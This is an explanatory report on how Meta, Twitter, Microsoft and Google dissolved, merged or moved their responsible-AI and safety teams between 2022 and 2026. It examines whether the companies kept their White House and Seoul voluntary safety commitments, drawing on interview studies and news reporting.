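# When AI companies dissolve the teams responsible for their safety commitments

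## What a safety commitment is, and what it means for a team to own it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publicly promise to test a model before they release it, to publish the results and, at the extreme, to hold back a dangerous model. Particular teams inside each company keep these safety promises. Between 2022 and 2026, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI broke up, merged or moved a number of these teams. The companies often said they made these changes to bring safety work closer to the people who build the products. Critics, including former team members, replied that a promise will probably lapse if nobody is in charge of it.

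A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will develop, test, release or report on its AI. Its owner is the team or named person inside the company responsible for making sure the company keeps it. Adherence means that the company did what it promised by the date it gave. A shortfall is a documented failure, full or partial, to do so.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

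In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists them. The first is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm to find its weaknesses. The other seven are sharing information, protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labeling AI-generated images and sound, reporting publicly, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

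Public reporting is the commitment that outsiders can check most easily. The companies promised to publish a safety report, also called a system card or model card, for every significant new model in scope. Each report would cover the model's safety tests, limitations and effects on society. A model was in scope only if it was more powerful overall than any the industry had at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a weaker model without a report and still keep its promise. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

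Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, while the earlier version covered models more powerful than the industry's best. They also note that the commitments remained in place after the US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

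The White House text mentions safety teams only once, in a general promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", and does not define "empowering". Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own test for this promise when they scored the sixteen signatories. A company passed if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed, although it had the highest total score of any company, 83% against an average of 53%. The scores rest on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of an empowered team. A company that scored zero may still have had a strong team, but an outsider could not tell. The same difficulty arises in almost every case of a dissolved team.

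In May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The promises, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

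The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as building on the American ones, and all eight White House headings reappear in them as current best practice. The Seoul text is more definite about teams, however. In its sixth paragraph, the companies commit to keeping their promises on risk, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so". Having an owner is therefore part of the promise. A company that broke up the responsible team and gave its work to nobody would fall short of the Seoul text even if it never released a dangerous model. But the wording does not require a single team or a separate one, so a company that spreads the roles over ten departments can say it has assigned them. The text also lets companies change their approach over time, provided they explain the change in public.

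Companies have kept the central promise unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that four companies joined after Seoul and that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. A separate METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six signatories, including Mistral AI and Inflection. IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

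A published framework does not always identify who is responsible. Meta (2025) wrote that "a leadership team" approves each model for release, but did not say there who sits on it. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose which internal groups are assigned to test a model, what resources those groups have, and how much time they get.

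### The four parts of ownership

A team that fully owns a commitment has staff and computing power, authority to delay or block a release, knowledge of what the company promised, and access to top management. A company can remove any one of these without changing the others.

A hypothetical company has promised to publish a safety report on the day it releases any major model. Eight people run the tests and write the report.

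- Suppose the company moves five of the eight to another project and gives their computing time to the training of the next model. The report still appears on the day, but half the tests are missing. The team has lost its budget.
- Suppose instead that all eight stay, but the head of product can now overrule them on dates. The launch comes forward by a fortnight, the team objects, and the report follows a month after the model. The team has lost its authority.
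- Or the people who drafted the promise change jobs. Their successors believe that it covers new models and not upgrades, so a major upgrade goes out with no report at all. Nobody decided to break the promise. The knowledge of it had gone.
- Or the team may hold a launch for one week, after which only the chief executive can extend the delay. It finds a serious fault and uses its week. Its warning has to pass through a vice-president whose bonus depends on the launch, and is still in that person's inbox when the week runs out. What the team lacked was a line to the top.

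Research on people who do this work has found all four weaknesses in practice. Thin staffing is a common complaint. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The reviewers also found progress since 2019, with more dedicated posts and more routine testing, but people in those posts still describe teams far smaller than the ones building the models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

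Safety teams lack authority more often than they lack staff. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One scientist, brought in to help with a major launch, recalled hearing that the product would ship in three months whatever the team found, even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures at the time. Other interviewees described models that no one understood from end to end because the original developers had left, which suggests that a company might easily lose track of a promise too.

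In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would stand up for the team when it got in the way of a launch. An interviewee of Ahlawat and colleagues said that all of such a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

These findings come from interviews with small groups of volunteers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Most of the work they describe concerns fairness, harmful content and transparency. Teams that test whether AI models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may have more influence, because those harms are harder for executives to dismiss. How far the findings apply to those teams is a matter of judgment.

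### Inside the product teams or apart from them

A company that breaks up a central safety team and places its members among engineers or researchers can fairly point out that reviewers who sit with a product team learn its plans early, while changes are still easy to make. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described good experiences when they joined at the design stage, and scrambles when a team called them in just before launch. A separate team can also lack products to work on. A member of one told Ahlawat and colleagues that the group had managers, engineers and designers but had to go around the company looking for products.

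Another argument is about scale. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing every product, so each product team kept its own standards. The point is fair, but academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms, and the director denied ever having noticed an ethical problem near a launch.

But an embedded reviewer who depends on a product manager for access, time and a good appraisal is badly placed to stop that manager's launch. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a dispute over a generative AI product in which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests. The product team saw the ability to make those requests as a selling point and kept it, though it accepted the cautious advice on other parts of the system. Some interviewees on the ethics side thought product managers should have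 the last word, because they also have to weigh cost and usefulness.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies an older model from corporate risk management to AI companies, dividing responsibility among three groups. The people who build a product manage its risks day to day, risk specialists advise and monitor them, and an internal audit unit, independent of management, checks the work of both and reports directly to the board. A later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argues for such a unit at the companies building the most advanced models, but acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its effectiveness depends on the quality of its staff.

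The dispute is more about what powers reviewers keep when they move than about which team they join. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), another interview study, lists several things that help responsible AI work succeed, including accountability spread across many teams, processes that hold teams to their commitments, and a route for taking problems to management. A company that spreads out its reviewers may lose nothing if it also builds those processes, but otherwise it has removed the owner of its safety commitments. None of this research measured whether companies kept their public promises more often under one arrangement than the other, so the general argument cannot settle any particular case.

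### Kinds of reorganization

In their announcements, companies tend to call several different events "restructuring". These events threaten different parts of ownership, and the last column below gives only the most likely loss from each.

| Kind | What the company does | What the commitment is likeliest to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Ends a team and moves its members into other teams | Shared knowledge, and a budget of its own |
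| Merger of teams | Combines two or more teams under one head | Priority, since the new team has other goals as well |
| Change of reporting line | Keeps the team but puts it under a different executive | The line to top management |
| Leader leaves without a successor | Keeps the team but leaves its top post empty | Authority, and someone to take a warning upward |
| Layoffs | Dismisses some or all of the team | Staff at once, knowledge soon after |

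Several of these can happen together. A leader resigns, say, and within days the company disperses the team.

Technology companies reorganize often, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Many build software using a method called Agile, which relies on small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction, and they change their team structures in the same way. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganization hurts ethics work in particular, because ethics workers have little formal power and depend on personal relationships and on knowing what others have already tried. An intern on one team had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had attempted. The finding is plausible, but the intern's case is the only one they describe in any detail, and they did not compare teams that were reorganized often with teams that were reorganized rarely.

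### Legal forms

A company's legal form is how it is set up in law and who controls it. An ordinary listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange, and its shareholders elect the directors, although a founder whose shares carry extra votes can keep control. A privately held company has no publicly traded shares and answers to fewer owners. Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit chooses the company's board and can put a stated mission ahead of investors' returns. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. These forms can overlap, as when a nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation.

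It is reasonable to expect a company with a mission in its charter to protect its safety teams better than one without. That protection is limited, though, because a company's legal form binds its directors, while executives usually decide which team reports to whom.

### Four questions for each case

The exact wording of a commitment determines what the company promised, including which models it covers and any date it sets. Many complaints about broken promises turn out to be about something the company implied or one executive said in an interview.

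Sometimes a company named the team responsible for a safety commitment in the commitment itself. More often, outsiders have to use job titles, blog posts and the accounts of people who left to infer who owned it before the company reorganized. The team may turn out to have had a budget and little else.

What happens to a dissolved team's work is a separate question from what happens to its members. A company may give every member a new post but assign their old tasks to no one, or it may lose all of them and hand the tasks to a capable successor.

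After a company dissolves the team responsible for a safety commitment, it may keep the commitment, keep it late, break it or rewrite it. Rewriting should be considered separately from breaking, because the Seoul text allows a company to rewrite a commitment if it gives its reasons. A company can therefore weaken a commitment openly without failing to meet it, even though the public ends up with less protection than before.

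Even a clear shortfall soon after a reorganization does not show that the reorganization caused it. Pressure to release ahead of a rival could lead a company both to break up a team and to skip a report. The company's earlier record on the same promise can help identify the cause. If its reports were already late while the team was intact, the breakup accounts for less of the shortfall than it seems to.

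## Meta, Twitter and Microsoft break up responsible-AI teams, 2022–2023

Meta, Twitter and Microsoft each closed a team that worked on the ethics of their products before the White House commitments appeared in July 2023. Meta broke up a second team, Responsible AI, four months later. For most of this period neither the White House text nor the Seoul text existed, so the promises at stake were those the companies had made in their own principles and blog posts, usually without a date.

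### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, before the company renamed itself Meta. Its roughly two dozen members included engineers, ethicists and people with a background in civil rights. Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, compared the team to a family doctor who sees patients early and refers them to specialists. Product teams consulted it before a design was built, and together they worked through ten "dimensions" of possible harm, such as safety, privacy and well-being, often with outside experts and people whom the product might affect. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the team wrote guidance asking designers of pandemic-related products to consider whether profiteers could exploit a tool.

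This work was advisory. Stewart did not mention any power to stop a launch, and she noted that other teams working on privacy and safety reviewed products before release. The team's advice could still be direct. PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's day-to-day leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier that year (Engadget, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*). A Meta spokesman, Eric Porterfield, told the Wall Street Journal that the company still shared the team's goals but thought "more issue-specific teams" were a better use of its resources (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*). He expected most members to continue similar work elsewhere at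 Meta, though the company did not guarantee them jobs. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned in July that teams would shrink (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

Porterfield's reason is partly convincing, because the specialists the team referred people to were still there. But Stewart had founded the team because privacy, safety and well-being overlap and sometimes conflict, and specialist teams are not set up to consider them together. The statement also did not assign the early design reviews to anyone. It is hard to call this a shortfall, since Stewart's post made no promise with a date or a measure.

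### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team studied how the company's algorithms treated different groups of people and published the results. Its head, Rumman Chowdhury, joined in late 2020 when Twitter bought her AI risk start-up. She had earlier co-written *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, the interview study of what helps such teams succeed.

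In the summer of 2021 the team paid outsiders to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped photos for previews. The winning entry found that the algorithm favored slim, young, light-skinned faces, and Twitter announced later that year that it would stop cropping previews. In October 2021 the company published a study of politicians' tweets in seven countries, which found that the ranking algorithm amplified the right more than the left in every country except Germany. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes both projects and warns that a company could reorganize such a team "out of existence" after a personality conflict or a budget cut.

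Twitter laid the team off a year later, in early November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk took over the company. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen laid-off members, including one from Chowdhury with a screenshot suggesting that Twitter had locked her out of her email. Fortune (2023) reported that the team was cut a few days before the main layoffs, which eliminated thousands of jobs. According to the members' own posts, the team was cut in the main round, so it is uncertain whether Twitter singled it out.

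The team's influence came from publishing. Platformer did not report that the team had a right to delay or veto a product, although Twitter did end photo cropping after the team's findings. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told WIRED that outsiders could hardly tell whether the team had any effect inside Twitter.

The work on political bias was incomplete. Twitter was confident that the amplification was real but could only guess at the cause, which might have been the algorithm or how users responded to different politicians. Chowdhury had argued that the debate about what to amplify belonged in public, but the company had not promised to finish the research. Former employees said that new work on political bias was under way when the layoffs came, according to Fortune. Because Twitter had dismissed the researchers, they could not continue the project in another department, as at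 least some of Meta's staff could with their own work.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including designers and philosophers. In a reorganization in October 2022, Microsoft moved most of the staff to other parts of the company, leaving about seven. It laid off those seven in March 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs.

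The Ethics and Society team was responsible for applying Microsoft's AI principles to particular products. Another unit, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the rules and principles. A former employee told Platformer for its article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. Ethics and Society showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine the harm a product could do. By 2022 it was examining the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

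In 2022 the Microsoft team wrote a memo about one of those products, Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that by typing an artist's name and a medium they could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The memo proposed that Microsoft stop users from entering the names of living artists and create a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched. Employees told Platformer that the company adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since the company could have made other changes. Either way, the team already lacked the authority to insist on its proposals months before the final layoffs.

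Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the October reorganization. Montgomery described very high pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products had already done to society, and he declined. He told the staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, but that the people building each product would do more of the work and a central hub would do less.

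An executive can sincerely believe that reviewers inside product teams will be quicker and just as careful. But Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the change, and the team was broken up about five months after he said it would survive.

Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, along with groups that advised senior leaders and helped engineers use responsible-AI tools. The company told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on its principles, both in the office and across its product teams. The six-year span weakens this reply, because the number could have risen over that time despite a sharp cut in the last six months. Microsoft still had a central office responsible for its principles at the end of the period, but it had lost the people who helped designers apply them to specific products. Montgomery expected the product teams to take over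 that work, but neither he nor the company named anyone who would check that they did.

Google, which had moved AI reviewers of its own, gave Fortune a similar assurance that month: responsible AI "remains a top priority".

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta's Responsible AI team had a closer connection to published promises than the other three. In June 2021 Facebook (2021) set out five "pillars" for the responsible use of AI:

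- privacy and security
- fairness and inclusion
- robustness and safety
- transparency and control
- accountability and governance

The company presented the team as its dedicated group for this work, but the team was not responsible for all five pillars. A company-wide Privacy Review handled most of the first, and an AI Red Team tested the systems that protect Facebook from abuse. The Responsible AI team's own projects fell mainly under fairness, transparency and accountability. They included Fairness Flow, a set of tools that helps engineers detect statistical bias in a model, and a new method for assessing a product's effects on people. The team could build tools and offer consultations, but other people decided what to ship. The company hoped the new assessment method would "complement" its existing launch reviews, which suggests that the team had no launch review of its own.

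Meta reorganized the team twice. In June 2022 it broke up its central AI organization and moved Responsible AI into a group called Social Impact. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that a central organization had given the company leverage in some areas but had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products, so ownership of the AI systems would return to the product groups (Meta, 2022). *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* lists similar moves at Microsoft and Google from 2018 onward, but also notes that a central team makes it easier to set standards and share lessons while a technology is new.

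The change affected far more people than the ethics staff. Bosworth's argument was about product engineering, and he did not address in his post whether it also applies to a team whose job includes criticizing products.

By October 2023 the team had shrunk to about 25 people, after growing from 30 in 2020 to nearly 40, according to Business Insider reporting summarized in Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. Its purpose had also narrowed to what one insider described as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI organization until mid-2022, called the turn to compliance reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it. His view deserves some weight because he no longer worked there. Compliance work is also better protected than voluntary work because people outside the company can demand it.

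In November 2023 Meta dispersed its remaining responsible-AI staff. Most went to the generative AI group, which builds products that produce text and images, and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson told Reuters (2023) that Meta wanted the staff closer to core product development, and that those joining the generative AI group would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company.

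Outside analysts saw merit in this. Kashyap Kompella, who runs an analyst firm, said in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* that ethics staff and engineers would each benefit from better understanding the other's goals and constraints. He recommended that companies involve ethics staff during development and keep a separate layer for legal, risk and compliance oversight. Microsoft's arrangement after March 2023 was closer to this advice than Meta's announced plan. Meta said where the staff would go but mentioned no central unit to oversee their work. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta may have expected new laws to make compliance more pressing than internal ethical advice.

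Meta's explanations are harder to reconcile with one another. In 2022 it closed Responsible Innovation, saying that issue-specific teams did the job better. Stewart had listed responsible uses of AI among the subjects on which her team referred people to specialists. Fourteen months after that closure, Meta broke up the specialist team for that subject too. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Meta restructured its AI teams again in May 2025, so the staff's new placement was not settled either.

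### What became of the Responsible AI team's work

Meta had described several specific outputs by the time it dispersed the team. The table draws on Meta's posts of June 2021 and January 2023 and, for system cards, on the Business Insider report. Meta's system cards are short public explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see, unlike the safety reports that other companies publish under that name.

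| Output | What Meta said it would do | Stage reached, with date |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Flow | Extend similar measurement to all its AI products, no date | In use on some types of model, June 2021 |
| Fairness goals for product teams | Eventually require them across the company, no date | Central AI organization beginning to adopt them, June 2021 |
| AI impact assessment | Use it alongside launch reviews, no date | Development begun, June 2021 |
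| Model cards for Instagram | Cover every Instagram model by the end of 2022 | In use on systems that police content and abuse, June 2021 |
| Casual Conversations v2, data for testing whether AI works equally well for different people | Release it in 2023 | In preparation, January 2023 |
| Variance Reduction System, which evens out who sees housing ads | Extend it to job and credit ads, no date | Rollout begun, January 2023 |
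| System cards | No target given | More than 20 published, October 2023 |

Only two of the seven had a deadline, and the Responsible AI team shared responsibility for the Instagram one. Facebook credited a separate Instagram Equity team with the most progress on model cards. Eleven days into the new year, after the deadline had passed, Meta (2023) published a long update on its responsible-AI work. It covered model cards for two research models but did not report whether Instagram had met its target. It also left out Fairness Flow, the fairness goals and the impact assessment. Meta had thus stopped reporting publicly on several aims ten months before it dispersed the team, though the omissions do not prove that any project had ended.

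The Variance Reduction System was in a stronger position than Fairness Flow because Meta designed it as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The department therefore had a reason to ask about the system whoever ran it inside Meta, while nobody outside the company had comparable power over Fairness Flow. The system compares the people who see a housing ad with the wider group the advertiser could have reached, and adjusts delivery if the two differ too much by sex, age or estimated race.

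Meta's November statement, as Reuters reported it, did not name a new owner for any of these outputs, and neither Reuters nor TechTarget identified any output that had stopped. Reports from the time therefore show where the staff went but not what happened to each output. To find out, an outsider would have to trace every tool and dataset separately, and would probably need Meta's help with internal tools such as Fairness Flow.

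The general principles are easier to follow but less informative, because a company can keep them on its website regardless of how many staff it has. Meta's *Responsible AI* page restates the five pillars as "core values", such as testing AI systems to ensure they behave safely.

Meta dispersed its responsible-AI team four months after signing the White House promise to empower trust and safety teams. The promise is loose enough for Meta to argue that it had moved the same people to where they would have more effect. Wang and colleagues later gave neither Meta nor Microsoft a passing score on this promise, so their scores do not distinguish Microsoft, which had kept a central office, from Meta, which had dispersed its team.

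### What ethics staff say about reorganization

Outsiders know how these four teams worked mostly from reporters and company statements. Ali and colleagues studied the same kind of work more systematically, partly during 2022, when Meta and Twitter closed their first teams. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. One researcher conducted all the interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and the group also watched about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars.

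The study's main concept is "decoupling", a gap between a company's formal policy and what its staff do or achieve. Few ethics staff could order a change, so they tried to close that gap by persuasion. One, whom the study calls Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Another, Ayesha, described the diplomacy of asking engineers for help often enough to do her job without annoying them. Kate avoided the word "fairness" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product.

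These methods depend on particular people, and a reorganization changes who those people are. Ali and colleagues infer the damage to working relationships without describing a case of it, but the inference is sound because several interviewees said they relied heavily on personal contacts. The intern with three bosses, whom the study calls James, thought managers were treating the organization like a website, trying one layout after another to see which improved the numbers.

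If reorganization does cause ethics staff to lose their contacts, Microsoft's changes of October 2022 may have done more damage than the reduction in staff alone. The seven people who remained had the same task but had lost most of the colleagues they relied on to do it, and they told Platformer that the smaller team struggled to carry out its plans. The staff whom Meta moved into its generative AI group might have fared better, because they would have had fewer groups to persuade and closer daily contact with the engineers. But they would also have had less reason to know what the rest of Meta was doing.

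A small check by Ali and colleagues complicates the case for central responsible-AI teams. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their own company. This was not a representative survey, but a central team cannot protect much if the people making the products do not know it exists.

Formal procedures seem to offer a way to avoid depending on personal contacts. A small minority of interviewees worked at companies that assessed the impact of every product at the start and then required a committee to approve sensitive uses. They mostly spoke well of this process. Product teams have to complete such an assessment whether or not they know anyone in ethics, so the requirement can remain in place when staff change. Most interviewees had no such process and envied the existing checks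 for privacy and security. Meta's unfinished impact assessment might have become such a procedure.

Ali and colleagues build on the article *Owning Ethics* (2019), in which Metcalf, Moss and boyd call people in these posts "ethics owners". Ali and colleagues say the article traces the owners' difficulties to beliefs common in technology companies: that technology can solve most problems, that talent is rewarded on merit, and that the market should decide. If a company responds to criticism by appointing an ethics owner, that person still has to work among colleagues who hold those beliefs, and may have no more power than before.

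People with a grievance may have been more willing to volunteer for this study, but the worst experiences may also be missing from it. Many people refused an interview because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised them against it, and some who took part worried about their jobs. Ali and colleagues also changed the names of people and companies to protect them, so nobody can compare an interviewee's account with what that person's employer had promised in public.

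## Google merges Brain with DeepMind and moves its AI reviewers, 2023–2026

Google merged its two main AI labs in April 2023. Between January 2024 and September 2026 it also moved three groups of people who reviewed or studied its AI for possible harm. It did not dismiss these groups outright, as Twitter had dismissed its ethics team, so the effect of the moves depends largely on whether the groups' work and authority moved with them.

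Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. DeepMind's leaders had earlier tried to get a different legal structure for their lab.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's senior managers later negotiated for more independence from Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but Google executives would hold most of its seats.

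DeepMind already had its own ethics bodies. It had an ethics board, whose members it declined to name, and in 2017 it opened a research unit on ethics and society. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* describes an ethics team, a safety team, and public pledges against using its technology in lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

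DeepMind's leaders asked for a new legal form, and its owner refused. The request suggests that they did not think internal teams and good intentions would be enough, although they may also have wanted independence for ordinary reasons, such as control of their budget. The refusal shows how little control a subsidiary has over its own legal structure. A separate board with legal duties might have resisted the reorganizations that followed, but it might also have approved them all.

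### The April 2023 merger

Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI lab inside Google Research. He expected the new unit, Google DeepMind, to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The public announcement, Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, added the aim of developing more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

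Before the merger, Jeff Dean led Google's AI and research work and Demis Hassabis led DeepMind. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. Dean became chief scientist, and Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that he moved out of management. The rest of Google Research continued separately under James Manyika.

In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis also created a Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of his research leaders. The board's job was to oversee the unit's research progress and direction, which is a different task from checking products for harm.

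DeepMind brought its ethics and safety teams to the merger. Google had two comparable groups, and the merger left both where they were. The first, the Responsible AI researchers, stayed in Google Research. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Google had put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, in 2021 to steady them after a public dispute over AI ethics. The second group, the Responsible Innovation team, reviewed projects against the company's published principles.

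No commitment with a deadline or a measurable target therefore lost its owner in the merger. It is less clear whether DeepMind's weapons pledge kept its owner. DeepMind made the pledge as a research lab partly separate from Google. After the merger, it built the flagship models that Google sells to businesses and governments, and Google chose the customers. This mattered little at first, because Google had its own rule against building weapons.

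### The Responsible Innovation team

Google's rule on weapons came from its AI Principles, which the company published in 2018 after a backlash over Project Maven, a defense contract. The principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. They also listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
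- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president of global affairs, announced a review structure for applying the company's AI Principles, in which the Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and made the initial assessments. WinBuzzer reported that Google had completed 100 reviews by then and that some had led researchers to modify work on visual speech recognition.

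Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the review process. A project team could take early questions to office hours or ask specialists to test its system for unfairness. Before launch, it could request a formal review. Reviewers estimated the risk from the size, likelihood and frequency of a possible harm. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as withholding a medical tool that might help doctors diagnose a disease. They could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or call for a broader rework, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Most projects passed on condition that the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

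The reviews could change a product. In 2022, reviewers examining two text-to-image models, Imagen and Parti, saw that unrestricted images of people could include deepfakes and violent or pornographic scenes, so Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models could generate them. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, showed that existing software could identify the photorealistic ones, and narrowed the ban to those. Google still withheld Imagen from the public because it tended to produce lighter-skinned people and stereotyped professions. LaMDA, an experimental conversational model, went through eleven reviews.

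Google chose these examples and would naturally pick ones that made the process look good, but they still suggest more influence than the Microsoft team had over Bing Image Creator in the same year.

Reviewing projects on request worked only if product teams were willing to ask. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company had changed this for its newest products by 2023 and reviewed all generative AI projects. It carried out more than 500 reviews that year, more than twice as many as the year before. Google has also referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with about 250 in 2022, so it may have counted different things at different times.

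Google had moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, calling the move a "milestone moment" in more centralized governance. A year later, it was planning to spread the team's work "across different functions" and build it into the company's general system for managing risk. The plan was reasonable, because a central team whose caseload doubles in a year needs more staff or more help from other departments.

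Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, left suddenly in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Google transferred 90% of the staff to Trust and Safety, a team in the global affairs division. The changes made employees question whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

Because nine in ten members went to the same place, the transfer was more like a change of reporting line than Meta's dispersal of its Responsible AI staff two months earlier. Their new division, global affairs, already had a connection to the reviews, since its head had originally announced them. But it also handles lobbying and public policy, so the reviewers now worked in the division that argues Google's case to governments. They had also lost the person who had run the process from the start.

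The work did get a named owner in Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, who signed the foreword to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) that May. The document described risk assessments of both a model and each product built on it, and a new team that looked for unexpected failures in generative AI products.

Richardson also signed Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which describes "leadership reviews" in which executives with expertise in responsible AI examine the test results and decide whether to launch. An executive who can refuse a launch has more authority than a reviewer who gives guidance, but may also feel more pressure to meet the launch date. By February 2026, Google (2026) was promising "expert reviews" of its AI launches. Judging by these accounts, pre-launch review survived the team's transfer, but outsiders cannot tell whether it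 became stricter or looser.

### The Responsible AI researchers join DeepMind

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI researchers from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that this would put the researchers "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He argued that this change and the recent moves into Trust and Safety together created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

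This division of labor is sensible, because researchers at DeepMind could deal with faults in a model during training, and Trust and Safety with faults in the products built on it. Google DeepMind was also adding to its own safety staff. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, it had formed an AI Safety and Alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley researcher, with a new team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

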